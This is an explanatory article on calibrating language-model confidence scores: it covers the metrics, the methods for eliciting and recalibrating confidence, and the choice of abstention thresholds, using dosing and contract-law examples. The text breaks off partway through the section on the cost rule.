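# Uncertainty estimates for language models: use in frontier development, medicine and law

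## What a calibrated uncertainty estimate is

An uncertainty estimate for a language model is a number given with an answer that states the chance the answer is right. Language models are programs that write text, and people now ask them medical and legal questions as well as everyday ones. Their answers read equally well whether or not they are correct, so readers need another way to tell which ones to trust. The measures for judging these estimates are older than language models. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published one for weather forecasts in 1950, and machine-learning researchers later adopted it along with several others.

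*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen. Each model wrongly approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the rules prohibit. In one case, a Reddit user asked about paracetamol, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 mg twice a day. That stays within the daily maximum of 4,000 mg but is double the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose.

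In the legal example, a seller in India breaks a property contract. The buyer hires a third party to complete the transaction without giving the seller notice, then sues the seller for the cost. The buyer cannot recover it because India's Specific Relief Act requires at least 30 days' written notice. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) put this case to Perplexity, a search engine that answers through a language model. The reply relied on a "7-day cure period" that the Act does not contain. Real contracts often have cure periods, so the wording would not alert a client to the error. Many errors of this general kind reach courts. One public tracker, cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations (invented or false content), 1,264 of them from 2026.

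A *confidence score* is a number from 0 to 1 attached to an answer and meant as the probability that the answer is correct. A score of 0.55 next to the dosing advice would give the user a reason to ask a pharmacist. A law firm could have a person check every answer that scores below 0.9. Both uses depend on the scores being accurate, and often they are not. John and colleagues had three systems rate their own confidence from 1 to 10 on 60 contract-law cases. Meta AI's average rating was 9.1, but it got only 68.3% of the cases right. A ten-point rating is not strictly a probability, but that is unlikely to explain the gap.

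### How a language model is made

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers build a model in two stages. In *pretraining*, they run it over a large body of text and adjust its parameters, billions of internal numbers, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. In *post-training*, they turn the model into an assistant. They train it on example conversations (instruction tuning), reward it for the kind of answer that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), and, in fields such as mathematics and programming, reward it when an automatic check finds the answer correct (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR).

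A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, not to the truth of a claim. A true statement can be worded in many ways, each with a low probability. Developers can still derive a confidence score from these probabilities, or have the model state its confidence in words. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities of a model that has only been pretrained match its accuracy fairly well. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) states that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen this match even when they raise accuracy.

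### The measures

For each answer *i*, all the measures below use the confidence score pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. N is the number of answers.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. Of the answers with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct, and likewise at every other level:

P(y = 1 | p = c) = c, for every confidence level c

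Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so a score of 0.8 on a single answer can't be called calibrated. *Discrimination* is how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones, regardless of how high or low the scores are overall.

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the usual measure of calibration. The evaluator sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

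ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m. Later work mostly takes the formula from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which in turn credits a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues. Zero is perfect. The result depends on where the evaluator draws the group boundaries, and as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain, authors rarely justify that choice.

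The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = (1 / N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that nobody can improve their expected score by stating a probability other than the one they believe. If an answer is correct with probability r and the stated confidence is p, the expected penalty is (p − r)² + r(1 − r). Only the first term depends on p, so the expected penalty is smallest when p equals r.

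*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random, and bet that the correct one has the higher score. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

AUROC = P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ · P(p⁺ = p⁻)

where p⁺ is the score of the correct answer and p⁻ that of the incorrect one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

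Two more measures apply once somebody acts on the scores. Suppose a system decides a case itself only when the score reaches a threshold t, and otherwise abstains or passes the case to a person. *Coverage* is the share of cases that it decides, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those cases:

coverage = n(t) / N

selective risk = (number of errors among the n(t) decided cases) / n(t)

where n(t) counts the cases with a score of at least t. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, trace the idea to a 1957 paper by Chow on machines that read printed characters and could reject the ones they were unsure of.

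### One hundred answers

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 60 of them, and 45 of these are correct. It assigns 0.6 to the other 40, and 24 of these are correct. In total, 69 answers are right and 31 are wrong.

In the upper group, accuracy is 45/60 = 0.75, which is 0.15 below the stated 0.9. In the lower group, accuracy is 24/40 = 0.60, which matches the stated 0.6. The ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

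For the Brier score, each correct answer at 0.9 adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, a correct answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The sum is 45 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 24 × 0.16 + 16 × 0.36 = 22.2, and dividing by the 100 answers gives a score of 0.222. More than half of that comes from the 15 wrong answers at 0.9.

AUROC compares each correct answer with each incorrect one, which gives 69 × 31 = 2,139 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 45 × 16 = 720 pairs, and the two tie in 45 × 15 + 24 × 16 = 1,059. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (720 + 529.5) / 2,139, or about 0.58, not much better than the 0.5 expected from random scores.

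A model that gets the same 69 answers right but assigns 0.69 confidence to every answer has an ECE of 0, because its confidence equals its accuracy. Its Brier score is 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.214, better than the 0.222 above. But every right answer ties with every wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5 and nobody can use the scores to tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Scores | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
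| 0.9 and 0.6, as stated | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| 0.69 every time | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 and 0.6, after correction | 0 | 0.209 | 0.58 |

The bottom row replaces every 0.9 with 0.75, the actual accuracy of those answers. The ranking stays the same, the miscalibration disappears, and the Brier score drops below that of the constant model. The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it splits into calibration, resolution (how far the groups differ in accuracy) and a remainder that depends only on overall accuracy. For the original scores, the split is 0.0135 − 0.0054 + 0.2139. Overconfidence raised the score by more than resolution lowered it, which the Brier score alone would not show.

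A hospital or law firm might use a confidence threshold to choose which cases a model decides. If the original model decides only the cases at 0.9, its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 25%, compared with 31% if it decides every case. The gain is modest because the model's discrimination is weak. Anyone who took the 0.9 literally would have expected 6 errors among those 60 cases, but there were 15. The constant model gives every answer the same confidence, so any threshold accepts either all of its answers or none.

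The constant model is an extreme case, but some real methods come close to it. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) compared several ways of producing confidence scores, including temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant to make them less extreme. The constants were large, mostly between 5 and 10, and pulled confidence on every question down towards the average accuracy. The ECE looked competitive, but the AUROC stayed poor. A model can also have a good AUROC and poor calibration, because AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, and a model can inflate them all without changing that ranking. A report on a confidence score therefore has to give both calibration and discrimination. Developers mostly give neither for their own models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model releases, including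 GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

A confidence of 0.5 can have different causes. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example question "Who won the race?" There may have been two races, and the model has both winners right, but the user did not say which race. Asking the user would resolve this ambiguity. If there was only one race, the training text may have left the model split between two names. This is a lack of knowledge, which a search or more training could fix. If the race is tomorrow and the two runners are equally good, the outcome is still open, and no amount of training will move a calibrated confidence away from 0.5.

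The literature calls lack of knowledge *epistemic* uncertainty and an open outcome *aleatoric* uncertainty. Ambiguous questions have no settled place, though many authors count them as aleatoric. Vashurin and colleagues give them a term of their own:

H(q) = E[H(q_zθ)] + E[KL(q_zθ ‖ q_θ)] + E[KL(q_θ ‖ q)]

Here H is entropy, which measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The letter z stands for what the user might have meant, and θ for a version of the model that fits the training data. E averages over both, and q is the overall prediction. The terms on the right-hand side are, in order, the open outcome, the ambiguity and the lack of knowledge. In each of the race examples the total is one bit, all of it from a single term. Ambiguity can be reduced by asking for clarification and lack of knowledge by improving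 the model, while an open outcome is a reason to abstain.

The split can help identify unclear questions. On 1,000 pairs of intact and deliberately damaged questions, with a small open Google model, the ambiguity term identified the damaged ones with an AUROC of 0.78, while the other two terms stayed near 0.5. On 1,971 questions, some of them naturally ambiguous, the ambiguity term reached 0.66 and total uncertainty only 0.52. An overall uncertainty score can therefore be nearly useless for deciding whether to ask the user what they meant.

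Researchers disagree about how well the kinds of uncertainty can be measured separately. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the standard definitions contradict each other. They imagine a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one certain of "yes" and the other certain of "no". Its epistemic uncertainty is at a maximum under definitions based on disagreement, but close to zero under definitions that count the remaining candidates. They also cite experiments in which estimates of the two classical kinds had rank correlations from 0.8 to 0.999. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, treat the distinction as an approximate guide, which seems about right. It helps in choosing what to do next, but the estimates of how much uncertainty is of each kind are less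 trustworthy.

Medicine and law still have clear cases. One user had taken 500 mg of paracetamol, which hadn't helped enough, and asked whether another 500 mg was safe. The question can't be answered until the user says when they took the first dose. Kousar and colleagues tested eight models, which recognised between 7.1% and 78.6% of such unanswerable questions. In law, a question may be open because the courts have not settled it. India's Supreme Court held in 2022 that a 2018 amendment did not apply to older contracts, then recalled that judgment in 2024. Meta AI answered as if the matter were settled and rated its confidence 10 out of 10.

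### One answer, or the question as a whole

Because the software draws tokens at random, a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The probability that a particular answer is right can therefore differ from the probability that the model will answer the question correctly. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes calibration to each of these targets. *Response calibration* compares a score with the correctness of one given answer. *Capability calibration* compares it with the model's expected accuracy on the question, μ, which is the share of answers that would be correct if the model answered the question infinitely many times. The researchers estimated μ from 100 answers per question.

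Say that 70 of the 100 are correct. A score of 0.7 is then a perfect statement of capability, and its Brier score against μ is 0. Against the individual answers the same score has an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The difference is the variance of correctness, μ(1 − μ), and Yang and colleagues prove that it accounts for the whole gap:

capability Brier = expected response Brier − average of μ(1 − μ)

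If 70% of a model's answers are right, a score of 0.7 on every answer is calibrated, but it can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. A score that can has to depend on the answer itself, for example on whether it contains an arithmetic error.

In their tests on three small open models, μ ranged from 0 to 1 among trivia questions on which a single sampled answer was wrong. They also predicted how often at least one of k attempts would succeed, which is 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ. For Qwen3-8B on a set of mathematics problems, predictions based on the known correctness of one answer had a mean squared error of 0.054 for one attempt and 0.154 for 64. A simple predictor they trained to estimate μ from the model's internal activity had lower errors of 0.047 and 0.013.

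A doctor or lawyer reading a model's answer needs the response score. The capability score is useful for decisions made before there is an answer, such as which model to use for a question or how many attempts to make.

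## How to get a confidence score from a language model

The methods a team can use depend on its access to the model. Anyone who can send a model a question can ask how confident it is, or ask the same question several times. Other methods need the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, which only some providers return. A few require a copy of the model because they use its internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The extra computation ranges from a few tokens to ten or more answers per question.

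### Asking the model

*Verbalised confidence* is a score that the model writes in its output. When prompted, the model gives an answer and then a number from 0 to 100, which the software divides by 100. This adds a few tokens to the reply, or one short call if the question about confidence comes afterwards. Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced the method in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) and noted that it mirrors how people express uncertainty.

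In another version, the model hedges in ordinary language instead of giving a number, and a second model turns the wording into a score, which requires one extra call. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick as the second model in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. Their prompt included sample answers about a television series. One that began with "I think" scored 0.8, and one that expressed uncertainty between two episodes scored 0.5.

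The confidence scores that models state are usually too high. Claude 3 Haiku answered 42.1% of Tao and colleagues' questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.498. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 0.92. Weaker models also ignore the requested format, and the researchers dropped 17% of responses on average because they could not extract an answer or a score. *Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which asking for a confidence score during the reasoning could change the reasoning and lower accuracy in mathematics. Developers can train a model to state better scores, but most users can't.

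### Repeated sampling

When a model is uncertain, it often gives a different answer if asked the same question again. To measure *agreement*, the software asks the question several times with random sampling switched on and calculates the share of answers that match the most common one. If seven of ten answers are 500 mg, the score is 0.7. Taking ten samples means generating nine extra full answers.

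Counting matches works for numbers and multiple-choice letters. In free text, "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer in different words. *Semantic entropy* deals with this by grouping the samples by meaning:

1. Sample, say, ten answers to the question.
2. For each pair, have a language-inference model check whether each answer implies the other. If both do, put them in the same group.
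3. Compute the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ p(C) · ln p(C)

where p(C) is the share of samples in group C. If token probabilities are available, they can replace the simple count.

Suppose the ten samples fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. Then

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy used with the natural logarithm. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Semantic entropy rises with uncertainty and does not run from 0 to 1, so it needs a further step, described below under recalibration, to become a confidence score. Besides generating nine extra answers, the method requires up to 45 pairwise comparisons, each in both directions.

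At a sampling temperature of zero, the model always picks its most likely token, so all the samples are the same and the entropy is 0 for every question. A poor inference model can put answers with the same meaning into different groups, which raises the entropy even though the answers agree. On multiple-choice questions, some of the agreement between samples comes from the position of the options. A developer can reduce this effect by shuffling the options between samples.

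High agreement among samples is also weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples, 50 per question, that 53 students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to reason step by step, 28% of such high-agreement answers were wrong. The students wrote their own prompts and did not log model versions, but Ding reran 48 of the questions with a fixed model version and again found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.41 for GPT-4.1.

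### Errors that a model repeats

Ten identical answers form a single group with a share of 1. Since ln 1 = 0, their semantic entropy is 0, whether the answer is right or wrong. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) argues that the mainstream methods share this problem, because they measure how consistent a model is with itself and cannot detect an error it makes every time. It compares them to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups without knowing the correct labels and can produce a tight group that is wrong.

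Measurements support the objection for repeated sampling. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for separating correct answers from errors that varied between samples, but only 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for separating them from self-consistent errors. Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

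Reasoning makes the problem worse in one respect, because wrong answers to the same problem agree more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with and without a written chain of reasoning, keeping each model's parameters fixed. Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If three of four wrong answers are the same, for example, the probability is (3 × 2) / (4 × 3) = 0.5. It rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, for instance from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8B model on a set of mathematics problems. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 0.37 to 0.14, and majority voting lost little overall. But the remaining errors look more certain when agreement between samples is used as a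 confidence score.

Defenders of consistency measures point to their high AUROCs on standard benchmarks. Chen and colleagues fairly object that easy cases dominate those averages, though how much this matters depends on how many of a model's errors repeat. Ensembles, which compare several independently trained models, offer a better defence. Chen and colleagues exempt them from their criticism but consider them too expensive because somebody has to train and run the extra copies. However, other developers have already trained many models, and a second model may not repeat the first one's mistake.

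### Disagreement between models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this with five open models of similar size from different developers. They sampled two answers from each, used a similarity measure to compare the meaning of the main model's answers with everyone's, and subtracted the average similarity from 1:

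total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and the other models' answers

Sampling two answers from each of five models takes as many calls as sampling ten from one. On average, the cross-model score had a higher AUROC than the single-model score on every benchmark, by 0.15 on questions that require combining several documents. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the 5% of answers with the highest self-consistency, the wrong ones differed clearly more from other models' answers than the right ones did. The method did poorly on summaries, where good answers can differ widely.

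A cheaper check lets the second model read the answer instead of writing its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, compute how surprised the second model is by each token of the answer:

cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σₜ ln pᵥ(tokenₜ))

where T is the number of tokens and pᵥ the second model's probability for each. In their example, one model says that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and a second model gives "1942" a low probability. If that probability were 0.02, the perplexity would be 50; at 0.9 it would be 1.1. The check takes a single pass through the second model and no labelled data. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, mean AUROC was 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own token-level uncertainty. On some trivia questions the model's own uncertainty did better. The first model can be closed,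 but the team needs token probabilities from the second for text it did not write, which usually means running an open model.

Comparing models helps less when they make the same mistakes, and the evidence on how often they do conflicts. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that were wrong on Colombian law questions chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of those law questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The answer format probably explains part of the difference between the two studies, since a multiple-choice exam gives every model the same tempting wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*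 (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors, which is a problem for teams that pair two leading models.

Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and counted how often two of them accepted the same false one. That rate depends on each model's error rate, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation ρ between their errors:

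shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the average within model families for one type of classifier, both will accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. With a correlation of 0.26, the average across families, the rate is 8.2%. If each model instead accepts 10% of false claims and the correlation stays at 0.36, the rate falls to 4.2%. In the actual data, mixing families made a negligible and inconsistent difference. Accuracy therefore matters more than difference when choosing a second model. Disagreement between the models is a useful warning, but agreement is only weak evidence that a claim is true.

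### Token probabilities

Where a provider returns token probabilities, a score costs no extra calls. For a multiple-choice question, the software can read the probability of the chosen letter. For longer answers, it usually takes the geometric mean over all n tokens:

score = exp((1/n) · Σₜ ln pₜ)

Token probabilities measure how likely a particular wording is, so a correct answer with many possible phrasings can get a low score. They are also less reliable on repeated errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, Tan and colleagues found that their AUROC fell from 0.82 on varying errors to 0.63 on repeated ones.

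Token probabilities can also mislead when a model reasons before it answers, because averaging over a long response dilutes the effect of a single uncertain token. If a response has 1,000 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, the average is 0.990. If one of them, perhaps a digit that the rest of the calculation depends on, has a probability of only 0.3, the average is still 0.989.

The other is that the reasoning already contains the conclusion. By the time the model writes the final answer, the text before it says what the answer will be, and the model only has to copy it. The probability of the answer given the question, P(a | q), averages over every chain of reasoning r that the model might have written:

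P(a | q) = Σᵣ P(r | q) · P(a | q, r)

When a model reasons before answering, the token probability of its answer measures only how likely that answer is given the one chain of reasoning that led to it. Suppose that half of a model's chains lead to A and half to B, and that each ends by stating its conclusion with a probability of 0.99. The answer's token probability is 0.99 either way, although the model is evenly split between A and B. Repeated sampling would reveal the split.

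Li and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence in eight open models on mathematics problems. Scores based on the whole response had average ECEs between 33% and 42%. Lowering the confidence for each token at which two models' predictions differed sharply reduced the average to 13%. The ECE of one whole-response score stayed near 45% whether a model solved 76% of the problems or 9%, which suggests that the tests contained about as many wrong answers as right ones. The 33% to 42% range would be different on an ordinary mix. Althoubi found that higher answer probabilities in the 8B Qwen3 model went with correct answers when reasoning was off, but with errors when it was on. Tao and colleagues, who averaged over the response, still got an AUROC of 0.785 for the same model with reasoning on. A team that wants to use token probabilities from a reasoning model has to test them on its own questions,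 including whether higher probabilities go with correct answers or with errors.

Access to token probabilities varies by model and changes over time. Tao and colleagues' results from May 2025 include token-probability scores for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, and Grok 2 and 3, but none for the Claude models, DeepSeek's own service or OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and providers change what they return, so this list is no guide to current products. A user can find out what a current product returns from the provider's documentation and a test call. The test call is worth making because a provider may accept a setting but ignore it, as happened with the switch for reasoning in a case Althoubi describes.

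### Asking whether the answer is true

In a method known as *P(True)*, the software shows the model the question and the model's own answer, asks whether the answer is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence score. This requires one short extra call and access to that token's probability. Any correct phrasing of the answer can score well, because the probability measures confidence in the verdict rather than in the wording.

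A model that checks its own answers has the same gaps in its knowledge as when it wrote them. On Tan and colleagues' science questions, AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.76 when its errors varied and 0.63 when it repeated the same error. Ding compared three scores for GPT-4.1-mini on 50 science questions. Their rank correlations with correctness were 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for verbalised confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but with so few questions, the differences may be due to chance.

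Chen and colleagues also classify P(True) as clustering, because high and low scores separate in a plot of the model's activations. This is a loose use of the term, since P(True) scores a single answer and forms no groups. Their more useful finding is that semantic entropy and P(True) flag mostly different questions. They compared the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain. The overlap they report works out to about 15% of each list, compared with the 10% expected by chance. A team that switches from one method to the other will send a largely different set of cases to its reviewers.

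### Classifiers on internal activations

A developer who has a copy of the model can train a small classifier, or *probe*, to predict from the activations whether an answer is correct. The developer collects questions with known answers, runs the model on them, saves the activations at the last token of each answer and fits the classifier. After that, each score takes almost no extra compute. Chen and colleagues exempt this method from their objection because the probe learns from answers that were actually right or wrong.

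Activations can hold information that is missing from the output. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small Qwen model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result while its activations still indicated uncertainty. This single example doesn't show how often activations reveal such errors. Tan and colleagues' probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.92 on varying errors and 0.79 on repeated ones, the best of the methods they compared. When they trained it on trivia and tested it on science, its AUROC on repeated errors fell to 0.73. Adding a probe on another model that read the same answer raised it to 0.83.

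Classifiers trained to detect errors usually do worse on new subjects. Gorbett and colleagues trained one to find false claims that two models had both accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar datasets and between 0.64 and 0.66 on new ones. They also describe a check that needs no labels, in which both models judge a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. The check misses cases where the models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

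Teams that can fine-tune a model can also train several adapters (small sets of additional parameters) on the same data with different settings and compare their probabilities, as in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026). The system gives a single answer only if the lowest probability any adapter gives that answer is above the highest probability any adapter gives each alternative. Suppose the adapters give A between 0.40 and 0.80. If they give B at most 0.30, the system returns A, but if one adapter gives B 0.60, it returns both. On multiple-choice questions, the system gave a single answer in 73–91% of cases and was right in 89–98% of those. Because the adapters share a base model, the method will probably miss errors that come from that model.

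### The 80-model comparison

Tao and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of the single-answer methods. They put the 12,032 multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, which range from physics to law, to 80 models and scored each response in three ways: by the number the model stated, by its token probabilities and by its wording. A selection of the results:

| Model | Accuracy | Stated number: ECE / AUROC | Token probabilities: ECE / AUROC | Wording: ECE / AUROC |
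|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.449 | 0.361 / 0.599 | 0.366 / 0.539 | 0.334 / 0.755 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.697 | 0.228 / 0.689 | 0.149 / 0.688 | 0.218 / 0.705 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 0.841 | 0.099 / 0.733 | 0.042 / 0.791 | 0.092 / 0.726 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.176 / 0.748 | 0.074 / 0.684 | 0.166 / 0.748 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.782 | 0.119 / 0.755 | – | 0.118 / 0.747 |
| DeepSeek reasoning model | 0.846 | 0.055 / 0.776 | – | 0.094 / 0.741 |

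Averaged over all the models, wording scored about 10% better than the next-best method on both measures, and Tao and colleagues recommend it. The advantage is much less clear for strong models. GPT-4.1's token probabilities were better calibrated than its wording, and its stated numbers ranked answers as well as its wording did. The researchers also acknowledge that part of the lead comes from the weakest models, which often ignored the instructions. The judge rated their malformed replies as uncertain, and most of those replies were wrong anyway. All three methods ranked answers better in subjects such as mathematics and health than in law or history.

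The study also concludes that reasoning improves uncertainty estimates without needing higher accuracy, but the table suggests more simply that the estimates improved because accuracy rose. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose by 0.144 and the ECE of its wording fell by 0.126. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.92 without reasoning and 0.93 with it, so its confidence hardly changed while its accuracy moved closer to it. On harder questions, the same model could well be as overconfident as before.

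For the Qwen3 models without reasoning, Tao and colleagues also drew ten additional samples per question and used the share that matched the original answer as the confidence score. With the 32B model, this score had an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.82, better than any single-answer method. With the 8B model, its AUROC was 0.73, no better than wording alone.

Althoubi's newer comparison tests whether confidence scores help to choose among several sampled answers. It covers seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, on eight open models (four of them reasoning models) and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted vote picked the same answer as the majority vote 98.5% of the time, so a score can have a respectable AUROC and still change almost no decisions.

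### Recalibration

Most of these scores need adjusting before anyone can read them as probabilities. All three standard methods for adjusting them use a calibration set, which contains cases with known answers that the model was not trained on. The examples below use the 100 answers from the previous section, where accuracy was 75% at a confidence of 0.9 and 60% at 0.6.

*Temperature scaling*, which the previous section mentioned, has a single constant T to fit. For a single confidence p, the raw score that it divides is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)):

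new log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) / T

The developer picks the T that gives the known outcomes the highest probability. For the 100 answers, T is about 1.9, which turns 0.9 into 0.76 and 0.6 into 0.55. The ECE drops from 0.09 to about 0.02. It does not reach 0 because the same T applies to both groups, and the scores at 0.6 were already right. A small calibration set is enough because T is the only number to fit. Stated confidences of exactly 0 or 100% have infinite log-odds, so the developer first has to move them slightly toward 50%.

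*Platt scaling* fits a slope a and an offset b:

new confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

The score s can be any score, including semantic entropy, for which a will be negative. When s is the log-odds, a = 0.39 and b = 0.25 turn 0.9 into 0.75 and 0.6 into 0.60, the correct values for the two groups. Two parameters can always fit two groups, so this fit doesn't show how well the formula will work on new cases.

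*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the probability of a correct answer never falls as the score rises. It replaces each score with the observed accuracy of its group, and merges neighbouring groups when the higher-scored one is less accurate. For example, if answers scored 0.7 are right 60% of the time and an equal number scored 0.8 are right 50% of the time, both groups get 0.55. The method can fit any rising curve, but it needs more data. As a rule of thumb, it fits noise with fewer than a thousand cases.

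Recalibration can greatly improve calibration, and Abbasli and colleagues report that scaling improved the confidence estimates of Mistral 7B. Recalibration does little to improve discrimination, because all three methods largely preserve the order of the scores. A repeated error that scored higher than most correct answers will still score higher than them afterwards.

### Choosing a method

Verbalised confidence with recalibration is a sensible starting point because it needs only the model's text output and a calibration set. A more demanding method is worth using if it improves AUROC enough on the team's own questions.

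| Access | Method | Extra cost per question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from one model, small budget | Stated number or hedged wording | A few tokens, or one call to a judge | Overconfidence |
| Text from one model, about ten calls | Agreement for short answers, semantic entropy for free text | Nine answers, plus comparisons of meaning | Cannot see repeated errors |
| Text from several models | Cross-model disagreement | Eight answers from other models and one from the same model | Shared errors; many valid answers |
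| Text, plus a second model the team runs itself | Cross-model perplexity | One pass through the second model | Shared errors |
| Token probabilities | Probability of the answer | None | Misleading after reasoning |
| Token probabilities | P(True) | One short call | Same gaps in knowledge as the answer |
| A copy of the model and labelled answers | Classifier on activations | Almost none after training | New subjects |
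| A copy of the model and the means to fine-tune it | Disagreement among adapters | One pass per adapter, more for free text | Errors from the shared base model |

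## How to set the point at which a model abstains or refers a case

A team that acts on confidence scores has to choose the threshold above which the model decides. The best threshold depends on how much harm errors do and how much work reviews take. A team that has promised to keep the error rate under a limit also needs evidence that its threshold does so.

### The cost rule

Let E be the cost of a wrong decision, R the cost of a human review and p the calibrated probability that the model is right. If the model decides, the expected cost is (1 − p) · E. If a person reviews the case, the cost is R, assuming for now that the reviewer is always right. The model should decide when

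(1 − p) · E < R, which is the same as p > 1 − R/E

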